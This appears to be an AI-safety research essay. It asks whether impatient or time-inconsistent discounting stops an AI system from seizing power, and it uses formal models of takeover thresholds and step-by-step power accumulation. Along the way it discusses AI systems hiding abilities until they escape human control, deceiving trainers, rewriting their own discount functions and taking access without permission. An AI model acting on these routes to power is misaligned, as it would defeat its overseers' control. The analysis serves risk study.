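# Power Gained in Steps That Each Pay Off: Does Impatience Still Block a Power Grab?

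## Discounting, changes of mind and the pursuit of power

Temporal discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists, psychologists and biologists use the idea to explain why people and animals so often take a small reward now over a larger one later, and engineers build it into many artificial agents as a number in the formula the agents maximise. In AI safety, discounting bears on the fear that an AI system might carry out a power grab, meaning a course of action that ends with the system holding large and lasting control that others did not intend it to have. A power grab would probably take many steps and a long time. An agent that cares little about the future, or keeps changing how it values the future, therefore seems unlikely to carry one out, but this depends on how much reward each step brings and when.

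### Why power serves most goals

In this debate, power means anything that helps an agent reach many different goals, including resources, access, influence and position. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, thinking better, having better technology and holding more resources. An agent can have these aims without valuing power for its own sake. For example,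 a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it has more computers and will stop calculating if someone switches it off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. The first claim does not establish the second. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He points out that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. He argues that the thesis is more predictive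 when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Even an agent with no scruples might not pursue power that would be useful to it, because much of the value of power lies in what it makes possible later. The discounting barrier is the claim that steep or inconsistent discounting stops an agent from starting or finishing a long power grab. An agent that discounts steeply weighs sacrifices and risks today against a prize too distant to count, and one that discounts inconsistently may begin and then drop the plan when it requires a large sacrifice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions for an AI system to seek power in this way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that misaligned agents choose confrontation if they are sufficiently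 far-sighted.

According to the stepwise counterargument, an agent can take every step towards a power grab without giving any weight to the distant outcome, as long as each step is worth taking for its own near-term return. Extra computing capacity, access to a system or influence over a decision is usually useful soon after an agent gets it.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight an agent puts today on a payoff that arrives t periods later, with D(0) = 1. A payoff of X that arrives in t periods is worth X × D(t) today.

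Exponential discounting sets D(t) = δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Machine-learning researchers usually write γ instead of δ. With δ = 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a payoff two periods away for 0.81. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) stress in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that the definition of rationality does not require this form, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, called his own assumptions arbitrary. There are still decent reasons to use it. It suits an agent that faces a constant chance of dying in each period, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting*. It is also standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) observe in *Why wait?* that designers in this field deliberately make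 agents impatient through the discount factor.

Hyperbolic discounting, in its simplest form, gives a reward at delay t the weight D(t) = 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means steeper discounting. An exponential discounter's weights fall at the same proportional rate at every delay, whereas the hyperbolic rate, κ/(1 + κt), shrinks as the delay grows. So a one-day wait matters a lot to the agent if it starts today and hardly at all if it starts a year from now. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent unsure how hazardous its world is ends up with exactly this curve when it averages over a suitable spread of hazard rates, so the curve need not be a quirk of psychology.

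The third function, β-δ or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, keeps D(0) = 1 and sets D(t) = βδ^t for every delay of one period or more. When β is below 1, it represents present bias. It reduces the value of everything that arrives after the current period by the same factor, in addition to ordinary exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak proposed this function in 1968. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, concede that the model, like any model, is not "correct", but defend it as useful and tractable.

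The three can agree about tomorrow and disagree enormously about next week. With the parameters below, each agent halves a payoff one period away.

| Discount function | Weight after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 10 periods | Can a ranking reverse with time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | No |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Yes |
| β-δ, β = 1/2 and δ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

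### When the passage of time changes a ranking

Suppose an agent can choose between a payoff X at delay s and a larger payoff Y that arrives k periods after X. An exponential discounter with discount factor δ prefers X if δ^s × X > δ^(s+k) × Y. Dividing both sides by δ^s gives X > δ^k × Y, which does not depend on s. The agent therefore never reverses its preference merely because the payoffs are closer in time.

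Bostrom relies on the same cancellation in a footnote about space colonisation. An exponential discounter can have reason to plan further expansion even in the remote future, such as launching a probe a hundred million years from now. The resources it would gain are worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources needed for the launch are discounted by the same factor, up to a constant. The previous footnote gives a contrasting case, in which a very high discount rate can strongly discourage investment in a new technology. The agent invests first and gets the return later, so the return is discounted more than the investment. The total length of a plan therefore matters much less to an exponential discounter than the delay between each investment and its return.

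Hyperbolic discounters do change their minds. Miller and Yampolskiy use the discount function 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. Suppose an agent knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30, now one day away, is worth 30/2 = 15. The agent takes the 16, even though it has learned nothing new and neither sum has changed.

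An exponential discounter with the same offers waits for the 30 on both days if its δ is above 16/30, about 0.53, and settles for the 16 on both days if its δ is lower. A β-δ agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 behaves like the hyperbolic one: on Monday it compares 8 with 15 and plans to wait, but on Tuesday it compares 16 with 15 and takes the 16. The same reversal can happen with unpleasant work. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of such work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that most people would put the work off on the morning of April 1. With δ = 1, any β below 7/8 produces this reversal.

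The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only consistent discount function that depends on delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from a more general theorem. An agent keeps its rankings only if the relative weight of any two future dates is the same at every earlier moment. When weights depend only on delay, each extra period must therefore cut the weight by the same proportion, as δ^t does.

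### Impatience and inconsistency

Steep discounting and failure to stick to plans are different defects, though they are easy to confuse. Impatience means giving later rewards little weight, while inconsistency means that an agent's later selves disagree with its earlier ones. An agent can have either defect without much of the other.

An exponential discounter with δ = 0.1 is extremely impatient, valuing a payoff three periods away at a thousandth of its size. But it is also perfectly consistent, so it will carry out any plan it accepts unless it learns something new. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.01 still gives half weight to a payoff 100 periods away, which makes it patient by most standards. Yet it can change its mind. Offered 993 in 100 periods or 1,000 one period later, it prefers the 1,000, but once the 993 is available immediately, it takes the 993. Such reversals happen only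 when the options are nearly tied, so a mild inconsistency of this kind would upset few plans.

Cut-off horizons separate the two defects even more sharply. Lattimore and Hutter compare an agent that ignores everything after a fixed date with one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. The first agent is consistent because its cut-off doesn't move. The second agent's cut-off moves forward with every step, and they construct a case where this keeps it from ever collecting a reward. The agent may collect only once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that sees only the current step and the next one always finds that the next is better, so it waits forever. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would take the 3/4 at the third step.

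Lattimore and Hutter present this as the worst that inconsistency can do, and add that serious trouble seems rare among game-playing programs, which often search to a fixed depth. But the agent fails by preparing forever, not by abandoning its preparations. If waiting increased an agent's resources, inconsistency might prolong the gathering of power, even while it kept the agent from ever using that power.

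### Naive agents, sophisticated agents and costly stretches

The damage inconsistency does also depends on whether the agent foresees it. A naive agent expects its later selves to keep to its plan, while a sophisticated agent recognizes that they may not and takes this into account.

A gym membership shows the difference. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) mentions people who pay for one and never go, and the numbers here come from an abstract example in the same paper. Suppose joining costs 1 this week, exercising next week takes effort equivalent to 4, and the resulting fitness is worth 7 the week after. The agent has β = 1/2 and δ = 1. This week it weighs 1 + 4/2 = 3 against a discounted reward of 7/2 = 3.5, so a naive agent joins. Next week the effort counts as the full 4 and the reward still counts as only 3.5, so the agent quits and has spent 1 for nothing. An agent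 with no present bias would have given up 5 in all and received the 7. With these numbers, the agent never joins if β is below 1/3, a naive agent joins and quits if β is between 1/3 and 4/7, and it finishes if β is above 4/7.

A sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 foresees that it would quit, so it does not join. Alternatively, it commits itself in advance. The exercise falls short by only 0.5 next week, so a binding promise to pay a friend 1 for skipping it would be enough to make the later self go. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a more direct remedy that an AI system might have. It could rewrite its own discount function so that its later selves apply the weights its present self wants. In their Monday example, the altered agent would still value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10 on Tuesday, so it would wait.

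The step payoff is what an agent gains in a period by taking the next step, net of its cost and compared with the best alternative, including stopping. In the gym example, the step payoffs are −1 for joining and −4 for exercising, because the fitness comes only afterwards. A costly stretch is any part of a path that includes at least one step with a negative step payoff, so the whole route to fitness is a costly stretch.

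Now suppose the gym charges no joining fee and the class is fun, giving 5 of enjoyment the same evening for 4 of effort. The step payoff is +1, so the agent goes however small its β is, and gets fitter as a by-product. If a friend's party that evening offers 2 of enjoyment, the step payoff of the class falls to −1. The class is still pleasant on balance, but the agent will now attend only if it gives some weight to later fitness.

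Present bias can also make agents act too soon. O'Donoghue and Rabin separate activities with an immediate cost, such as writing a paper, from those with an immediate reward, such as seeing a film. Naive people put off the paper and see the film too soon. Sophisticated people, who foresee their own lapses, delay the paper less but see the film even sooner, because they see less point in holding out today if they expect to give in tomorrow. The bias that makes an agent delay costly steps therefore also hurries it into immediately rewarding ones, sometimes sooner than is in its long-run interest.

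## The case that impatience blocks a long power grab

Present bias makes an agent quicker to take steps with immediate benefits, so the case that discounting blocks a power grab depends on steps that require a sacrifice now and bring benefits much later. An impatient agent may never start such steps, and a time-inconsistent one may start and then give up.

Carlsmith names a prerequisite for each failure. The first is an adequate time horizon. The AI must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain the power and then use it. His example is a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computing capacity might help in principle, but there may be no time to do it. The second is adequate execution coherence, which means that the AI carries out its chosen plan without abandoning or undermining it by pursuing other priorities. He notes that people often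 fail to do this too.

An agent that needs three years to gain control and another year to benefit from it must care about outcomes four years away to have a reason to start, unless the steps themselves bring benefits along the way. Carlsmith expects many of the most problematic forms of power-seeking, those aimed at large amounts of resources and power, to require "a decent amount of patience", but he adds that the horizon required depends on how fast an AI can gain power and use it. If an AI could do both in an afternoon, a horizon of a few hours would be enough.

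He thinks existing AI agents already show execution coherence, at least weakly, and finds their time horizons harder to judge. He sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems that optimise over unlimited time. Many useful tasks seem too short to reward acquiring resources on a large scale, though helping a company grow over five years seems long enough. A system could also develop a long horizon without anyone intending it, for example by learning an idea of harmlessness that covers harm in the distant future.

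### How much patience a takeover requires

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an agent that can cooperate with people or take over. If it cooperates, it earns a reward r at every step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability p per step. Takeover always succeeds and permanently ends the risk of shutdown, but the agent loses a one-off amount C and earns nothing during the step in which it fights. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking over is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

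If C is zero, takeover is better when γ is above 1/(1 + √p). A 1% risk of shutdown per step gives a threshold of about 0.91, a 50% risk gives about 0.59, and certain shutdown after the current step gives 0.5. An agent with γ below 0.5 never takes over in this model, whatever the risk, because the one reward it would miss is worth more to it than all the rewards it would secure.

More patient agents will give up reward to take over. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, the agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up about 3.7.

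The model treats the whole takeover as one step, so it leaves out the most important feature of a long power grab, which is the delay before the reward. Suppose instead that the takeover takes n steps without reward, with no other loss and no risk of shutdown on the way. Its value is then γ^n × r/(1 − γ). The agent with γ = 0.99 would accept up to 68 such steps, and the agent with γ = 0.9 would accept only up to six.

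Length also matters if we relax the model's assumption that the agent earns no more per step after taking over than before. Take an agent with γ = 0.5 that faces a 50% risk of shutdown. If control raised its reward by half, it would accept a one-step takeover. If the takeover took ten steps without reward, control would have to multiply its reward by almost 700. So a very impatient agent might well grab power that is one step away, but a long approach without reward would still deter it. The model doesn't fix how long a step lasts, so the same γ could describe patience over minutes or over years.

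### Plans that an agent starts and drops

An agent can care enough about the prize to begin and still fail to finish. Kleinberg and Oren study this with a task graph, a network of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point is a state of progress, each arrow is a step that takes some amount of effort, and the agent has to get from a starting point to a goal. At each point, the naive agent adds up the effort along every route to the goal, counting the next step in full and multiplying the later steps by β. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates.

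In one of their graphs, an agent with β = 1/2 can choose among three routes. The steps cost 16, 2 and 2 on the first route, 8, 8 and 8 on the second, and 8, 2 and 16 on the third. The agent halves the cost of every step after the next one, so it evaluates the routes at 18, 16 and 17 and starts on the second. The second and third routes share their first step. After taking it, the agent compares 8 + 8/2 = 12 with 2 + 16/2 = 10 and switches to the third route, which it had rejected at the start. Its total cost is 26, compared with 20 on the first route.

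Kleinberg and Oren place a reward at the goal so that the agent can give up if the reward is too small. The agent quits when it currently perceives the cost of every remaining route as more than β times the reward. In the gym example, the simplest graph of this kind, the agent took the step with a cost of 1 but quit at the step with a cost of 4, before reaching the reward of 7.

Whether the agent finishes depends on the order and size of the costs. If the step costing 4 came first, the agent would compare 4 + 1/2 = 4.5 with the discounted reward of 3.5 and never begin. If the same total of 5 were spread over five steps costing 1 each, it would compare 1 + 4/2 = 3 with 3.5 at the start, and it would finish because the remaining cost falls with each step. Present bias therefore stops an agent when a step requires a large sacrifice, not merely because the plan has many steps, and the most effort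 is wasted when that sacrifice comes late. A power grab that ended in an open break with the system's overseers could fit this pattern.

### Plans that an agent keeps postponing

Some plans fail because the agent keeps postponing them while intending to act soon. In *Procrastination and Obedience*, Akerlof (1991) argues that repeated decisions can add up to a large loss even when the loss from each one is small. His best-known example is a package he put off sending for months.

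In Kleinberg and Oren's version, shipping the package takes a one-time effort c, and each day of delay costs x because nobody can use the contents. The agent inflates today's costs by b = 1/β. Shipping today feels like a cost of bc, and shipping tomorrow feels like c + x, so the agent waits whenever (b − 1)c is greater than x. Suppose β = 1/2, c = 10 and x = 1. Shipping today feels like 20 and shipping tomorrow feels like 11. The next morning the agent faces the same comparison and waits again. If it has 30 days and delivery is immediate, it ends up paying 40 instead of 11. Without a deadline it would never ship the package at all. (Akerlof's own package went out when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.)

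An agent could postpone the first unpleasant step of a power grab in the same way, fully intending to take it tomorrow. But this happens only if the agent loses little by waiting. If each day of waiting brought a 1% chance of losing a prize worth 2,000, a day's delay would reduce the prize's expected value by about 20, and the agent in the example would act today.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated planning agent that could stay where it received an instant reward or leave to collect a better one later. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to stay for one more step and then leave, so it never left. It behaved consistently at every other value of κ tested, which suggests that an inconsistent discount function often makes no difference to what an agent does. Another agent's effective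 horizon grew over time. It was too short-sighted at first to collect the delayed reward but later settled into a far-sighted policy, so an agent's early impatience does not always predict its later behavior.

An agent that foresees these lapses may still fail to carry out its plan. Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's later selves as players in a game, each with its own discount weights. In their example, an agent can take 4 now and finish, or take 1 now and leave the next move to its later self. The later self can then take 3 immediately and finish, or take 1 and receive 3 a period later. The present self gives the three periods weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking 4 now at 8, the early 3 at 5 and the patient plan at 9. But the later self gives the last two periods weights of 3 and 1, so it values the early 3 at 9 and the patient option at 6, and would take the early 3. Knowing this,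 the present self takes the 4 and never starts the plan it values most.

### How large a prize overcomes present bias

If the bias is mild, a larger reward can get the agent to finish these plans. In the graph with costs of 1 and 4, a reward of 8 is just enough. At the second step, the agent compares the cost of 4 with a discounted reward of 8/2 = 4, and it quits only if the cost is greater.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves more generally that a reward of 1/β times the total effort of the easiest route is always enough to bring a sophisticated agent to the goal. In this example, that reward is 2 × 5 = 10, although 8 would be enough.

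The proof works backwards from the goal, first showing that a sophisticated agent never expends more than 1/β times the effort of the easiest route. Suppose the next step on the easiest route takes effort x and the rest of that route takes effort y. The agent counts the next step as x/β and expects the rest to take at most y/β. The total is at most (x + y)/β, which equals the reward, so there is at least one step the agent is willing to take.

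Below that guarantee, raising the reward can make a sophisticated agent refuse. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a graph that an agent with β = 1/2, for whom immediate costs feel doubled, will cross for a reward of 9 or 11 but not for 10. After a first step costing 3, the agent can either pay another 3 to finish or pay nothing now and 5 later. With a reward of 9, it knows it would refuse the final 5, which would feel like 10. It therefore expects to pay 3 twice, which feels like 6 + 3 = 9 from the start. With a reward of 10, it would accept the final 5, so it expects to postpone. The total then feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and it refuses to start. It would reach the goal with a reward of 12, twice the cost of the cheapest route.

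The general guarantee does not cover naive agents. If a naive agent has to follow a single path, a prize of 1/β times the total cost is also enough. If it can take detours, it may keep choosing them, and its total cost can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. But for an agent that foresees its own behaviour, β = 1/2 is not much of an obstacle to a plan whose prize is worth a hundred times its cost.

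Lattimore and Hutter reach a related result without assuming β-δ discounting. They measure how much an agent loses, by its original standards, because it later departs from its plan. Apart from an arbitrarily small allowance for the distant future, this loss is at most a sum of the differences between the discount weights the agent uses at different times. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore do little harm. But the differences can add up over a long plan, and Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the loss comes close to this limit.

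The guarantee of 1/β also assumes δ = 1, so a longer delay does not reduce a future prize's value any further. Discounting that grows with delay is much harder to overcome. The table gives the smallest prize that would make up for a sacrifice of 1 made today.

| Discount function | Prize arrives after 1 period | After 10 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-δ, β = 1/2 and δ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
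| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |

Impatience is therefore a strong barrier only if an agent discounts steeply over long delays. Lasting control over many resources might be worth a hundred times what an agent gave up to get it, which is roughly what the hyperbolic discounter would require after 100 periods. It is hard to think of a prize large enough to make the exponential discounter with δ = 1/2 wait that long.

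### Agents that bind or rewrite their later selves

An inconsistent agent may also find a way to hold itself to its plans. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the present self values the patient plan at 9 and the alternative it settles for at 8, so it would give up anything less than 1 in value to control its later self's choice. Miller and Yampolskiy think advanced AI systems might often have inconsistent preferences. They argue that preferences that emerge unpredictably from a system's code will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are. I wouldn't put much weight on this argument, since we can't infer much from it about which discount functions training tends to produce. But their account of what such a system could do about its inconsistency doesn't depend on it.

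Their direct remedy would be to rewrite the discount function, replacing 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. A payoff on a given date then keeps the same weight as that date approaches, so the relative weight of any two dates never changes. This is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency.

The change also makes the system more patient as it ages. On the day of the change, a payoff one period away counts for half as much as an immediate one. Ten periods later, such a payoff counts for 11/12 as much, and 99 periods after the change, for about 99% as much. By then the system would weigh the next period much as an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 does.

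Miller and Yampolskiy also describe ways a system could bind its later self without changing that self's preferences. It could reduce the later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The later self might then follow the old plan because it recognised that its predecessor had been better placed to decide. They admit that this is dangerous and fails if the later self could face too many different situations for the earlier one to leave useful instructions. A long power grab against people who fight back would probably create that problem. A system that cuts its own intelligence and resources also gives up some of the power it wanted.

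They give six reasons why a system might not rewrite itself, at least at first:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its preferences.
- It may dislike the change itself, or have other goals that the change would set back.
- It may be able to bind its later selves by other means.
- It may prefer to wait until it is out of human control, so as not to reveal that it can modify itself.
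- It may lose too much by pausing. Because the universe is expanding, even a few nanoseconds' delay could put some resources permanently out of reach.
- It may lack a reliable clock for counting m, because time passes at different rates near a black hole or at close to the speed of light.

Only some of these reasons support the discounting barrier. Safeguards against self-modification or a strong dislike of being changed could keep a system inconsistent for a long time. But a system that hides its abilities until it escapes human control, or is too busy seizing resources to stop, is already carrying out a power grab. The problem with clocks matters mainly to a system that expects to travel through space.

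Self-modification also does not overcome consistent impatience. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.1 already agrees with its later selves about every trade-off between future dates. If it made them more patient, they would give up near-term payoffs that it values for distant ones that it barely values. That would be a loss by its own standards, so its time preferences give it no reason to make the change.

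## The case that steps which pay as they go need no patience

A very impatient agent would give up almost nothing today for control that arrives in three years, but it would still take extra computing capacity that repays the effort straight away. If enough steps of this kind lead to control, the agent could gain control without ever giving it any weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Steps that increase an agent's power usually bring it some benefit soon.
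2. This is true at many horizons, because resources that help over ten years often help over ten minutes too.
3. A sequence made up entirely of such steps can lead to large and lasting control.
4. An agent takes a step if its near-term benefit exceeds its cost and no alternative is better.
5. So no self along the way has a reason to stop, and neither steep nor inconsistent discounting blocks the power grab.

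The first three premises are claims about the world, which formal models and tests of AI systems can support or undermine. Whether the conclusion follows from them is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what "benefit" and "soon" mean.

### Who has argued something similar

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several authors defend parts of it, usually while arguing for something else.

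Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, comes close to making this case in *What failure looks like* (2019). He worries about "greedy" patterns, which tend to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well. Christiano expects such systems to gain influence at first mostly by being useful. They might sell services, or give sensible policy advice so that people consult them more often. These steps could pay off quickly.

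He doesn't discuss discounting, though, and the end of his story seems to require some patience. Once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the influence-seeking systems would stop behaving as intended, because they would care more about their influence after the catastrophe than about getting along with existing institutions. A system that ignored everything beyond the next hour would have no reason to wait for that moment. It might behave more like another of his examples, an automated corporation that takes the money and runs.

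Training could also make power rewarding in itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) expects AI systems to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. The paper compares this to people evolving a desire for social approval. A system that valued resources for their own sake would get its payoff as soon as it acquired them, so the first premise would be true for that system almost by definition.

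But Ngo and colleagues' main argument relies on long horizons. They quote Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and point out that this goal makes survival useful only until the coffee is fetched. They therefore focus on goals that apply over long periods, at large scales or in unfamiliar situations. They also describe a system whose goals conflict with what its trainers reward. If it plans far ahead, it keeps its goals by doing what the trainers reward until training is over. A system that plans only for the short term does what it wants immediately, so training changes it. Impatience would get in the way of a power grab that began with this kind of deception.

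Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also gives some support to the discounting barrier. It discusses AI systems that pursue reward or something closely related, and suggests that a system optimising for a single action might be less likely to take over than one optimising for a whole episode (a complete run of a task), although the two would usually behave alike. If the stepwise argument is right, this protection works only where no series of individually rewarding actions leads to control.

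### Plans that every discounter would accept

Suppose a plan has step payoffs x_0 now, x_1 in the next period, and so on up to x_T. An agent with discount function D values it today at D(0)x_0 + D(1)x_1 + … + D(T)x_T. Let S_t be the total of the payoffs through period t.

Each payoff after the first is the difference between two running totals, x_t = S_t − S_(t−1), and x_0 is just S_0. Substituting these differences into the sum and collecting the terms that contain each running total gives:

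Value = [D(0) − D(1)]S_0 + [D(1) − D(2)]S_1 + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)]S_(T−1) + D(T)S_T

As long as the agent never counts a later payoff more heavily than an earlier one, none of these weights is negative. They add up to D(0), which is 1, so the value of a plan is a weighted average of its running totals. Most of the weight falls on the final total if the agent is patient and on the early totals if it is impatient.

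If no running total is negative, the average can't be negative, so every exponential, hyperbolic or β-δ discounter finds the plan at least as good as doing nothing. The condition is also necessary if the result has to hold for every discount function. If the running total S_k is negative after period k, an agent that gives full weight to everything up to period k and none to anything later values the plan at S_k and refuses it.

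The running total starts at zero and must never fall below it. A plan that gains 3, then loses 2, then gains 3 again has running totals of 3, 1 and 4. An exponential discounter with δ = 1/2 gives these totals weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so it values the plan at 2.75. If the loss came first, the totals would be −2, 1 and 4. The same agent would still accept the plan, valuing it at 0.25, but an agent with δ = 0.1 would value it at −1.67 and refuse.

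The condition can also fail because of a loss at the end, in which case the patient agent refuses. Suppose a step brings in 1 today but carries a 5% chance that people will catch the agent ten periods later and impose a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, so the running total ends at −4. An agent with δ = 0.99 values that loss at about 4.5 today and holds back. One with δ = 1/2 values it at about 0.005 and goes ahead. Steep discounting therefore weakens the deterrent effect of distant punishments as well as the appeal of distant prizes.

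### Plans that survive reconsideration

The running-total condition is enough if the agent has to accept or reject the whole plan at the start, but not if it can stop partway. Suppose the plan has payoffs of 3, −2 and 3, and the agent has δ = 1/2. By the second period it has already received the first 3, and continuing is worth −2 + 3/2 = −0.5, so it stops. It already preferred this at the start, because taking the first 3 and stopping was worth more to it than the whole plan's 2.75. It would need a δ of at least 2/3 to continue.

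A β-δ agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 stops at the same point, though at the start it intends to finish because it values the whole plan at 3 + (−2 + 3)/2 = 3.5. In the second period, the loss of 2 counts in full and the final gain of 3 counts for only 1.5, so it quits.

An agent that reconsiders in period k values only what is left, x_k + D(1)x_(k+1) + D(2)x_(k+2) and so on. Earlier gains drop out because the agent keeps them whatever it does next. So for every possible discounter to continue, the running totals must stay non-negative when restarted from zero in any period. The first total after a restart in period k is x_k, so every step's payoff must be non-negative. If every payoff is non-negative, all the running totals are too.

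The condition has to be this strict to cover every discounter, patient or not, because an agent that gives no weight to the future looks only at x_k and stops as soon as it is negative. But most agents are less extreme. With δ = 0.9, an agent will accept a loss of 2 now for a gain of 3 one period later, so it can get through small stretches of losses.

The guarantee also compares continuing only with stopping. Suppose an AI system can either take access without permission, worth 2 now and nothing later, or keep its operators' trust, worth 1 now and 5 a year from now. With a yearly δ of 0.1, it values trust at 1.5 and takes the access. With a δ of 0.9, it values trust at 5.5 and keeps the trust. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold for very impatient agents, which choose by the near-term payoff alone. A patient agent might pass up a step that benefits it now for something better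 later, though the later option could be a more effective way to gain power.

### What counts towards a step's payoff

Large early gains alone don't make an agent willing to take a later loss. An agent that gives no weight to the future will refuse an eleventh step that loses it 1 and brings no immediate gain, even if the first ten steps gained it 1,000, because it prefers 1,000 to 999.

However, early gains can improve the payoffs of later steps. Suppose a step takes effort worth 4 and immediately brings in 2, so its step payoff is −2. If computing capacity gained earlier cuts the effort to 1, the payoff becomes +1. Wealth can have a similar effect, since an agent with 1,000 processors would probably mind losing ten of them less than an agent with 20 would. An agent that gains some power early could therefore avoid some of the losses it would otherwise take on the way to more.

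A step's payoff doesn't include benefits that would continue if the agent stopped before taking it. Suppose the first step gives an agent a permanent income of 1 per period, and a later step lowers that period's income by 0.5 and brings no immediate benefit. The agent still gains 0.5 in that period, but it would have gained 1 by stopping, so the step's payoff is −0.5 and a sufficiently impatient agent will refuse it. A power grab can therefore be profitable in every period and still include steps that an impatient agent would refuse.

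A step's payoff includes any benefits the agent would lose by stopping. If the agent must keep earning money to keep a rented server online, the payoff from earning includes the use of the server. The agent might then have to keep taking steps just to hold on to what it already has.

### How soon is soon enough

The earlier abandonment example, with costs of 1 and then 4 and a reward of 7 at the end, turns out differently if the reward is split between the steps. Suppose the agent gets 2 for the first step and 5 for the second. If each payment arrives in the same period as the effort and the agent counts it in full, each step has a net payoff of +1, so the agent finishes whatever its β.

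Kleinberg and Oren use a stricter rule, under which a reward counts as future even if it arrives right after the effort. With β = 1/2, the agent starts as before but quits at the second step, where the cost is 4 and the reward feels like only 2.5. It still ends with a net gain of 1, because the first step had a cost of 1 and a reward of 2.

| How the agent receives the 7 | What it compares at the second step | It finishes if |
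|---|---|---|
| All at the end, counted as future | 4 with 7β | β is at least 4/7 |
| 2 and then 5, counted as future | 4 with 5β | β is at least 4/5 |
| All at the end, counted as present on arrival | 4 with 7 | β is at least 1/3 |
| 2 and then 5, counted as present on arrival | 4 with 5 | β takes any value |

If payments count as future, splitting the reward makes the agent less likely to finish. An agent with β = 0.6 would finish for the lump sum but not for the two payments, because the 2 it already has can't motivate the second step. This is true of any single path with δ = 1. Before each step, the agent gives every payment ahead of it the same weight, β, so making a payment earlier doesn't help with the steps before it and leaves less to motivate the steps after it.

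A short delay can also lead a naive agent to procrastinate. Suppose a step loses 4 now and gains 5 in the next period, with β = 0.9 and δ = 1. Taking the step today is worth −4 + 4.5 = 0.5, but taking it tomorrow is worth 0.9 × (5 − 4) = 0.9, so the agent waits, and tomorrow it faces the same choice. Waiting would have to reduce its payoff by at least 0.44 per period before it acted. If the 5 arrived immediately, the agent would act at once, because acting today would be worth 1 and waiting would be worth 0.9.

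For an agent with present bias, "soon" means within whatever the agent treats as the present. For an AI system, the present might be a single action or a whole episode, depending on how its designers trained it. If the system weighs all rewards within an episode equally, a step's gains come soon enough when they make up for its losses by the end of that episode.

Exponential discounters tolerate short delays better. Suppose each of ten steps costs 1 and returns 3 one period later. An agent with δ = 1/2 values each reward at 1.5 when it takes the step, so it takes every step. If the whole 30 came one period after the last step instead, the agent would value it at about 0.03 at the start and would refuse. When each step brings its own reward, a thousand steps require no more patience than ten.

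Even so, this agent needs a little patience unless every step brings its return immediately. Giving up c now for a return of r after k periods breaks even only if δ^k is at least c/r. With δ = 0.1, if the return comes one period later, it must be at least ten times what the agent gives up, and if it comes two periods later, at least a hundred times.

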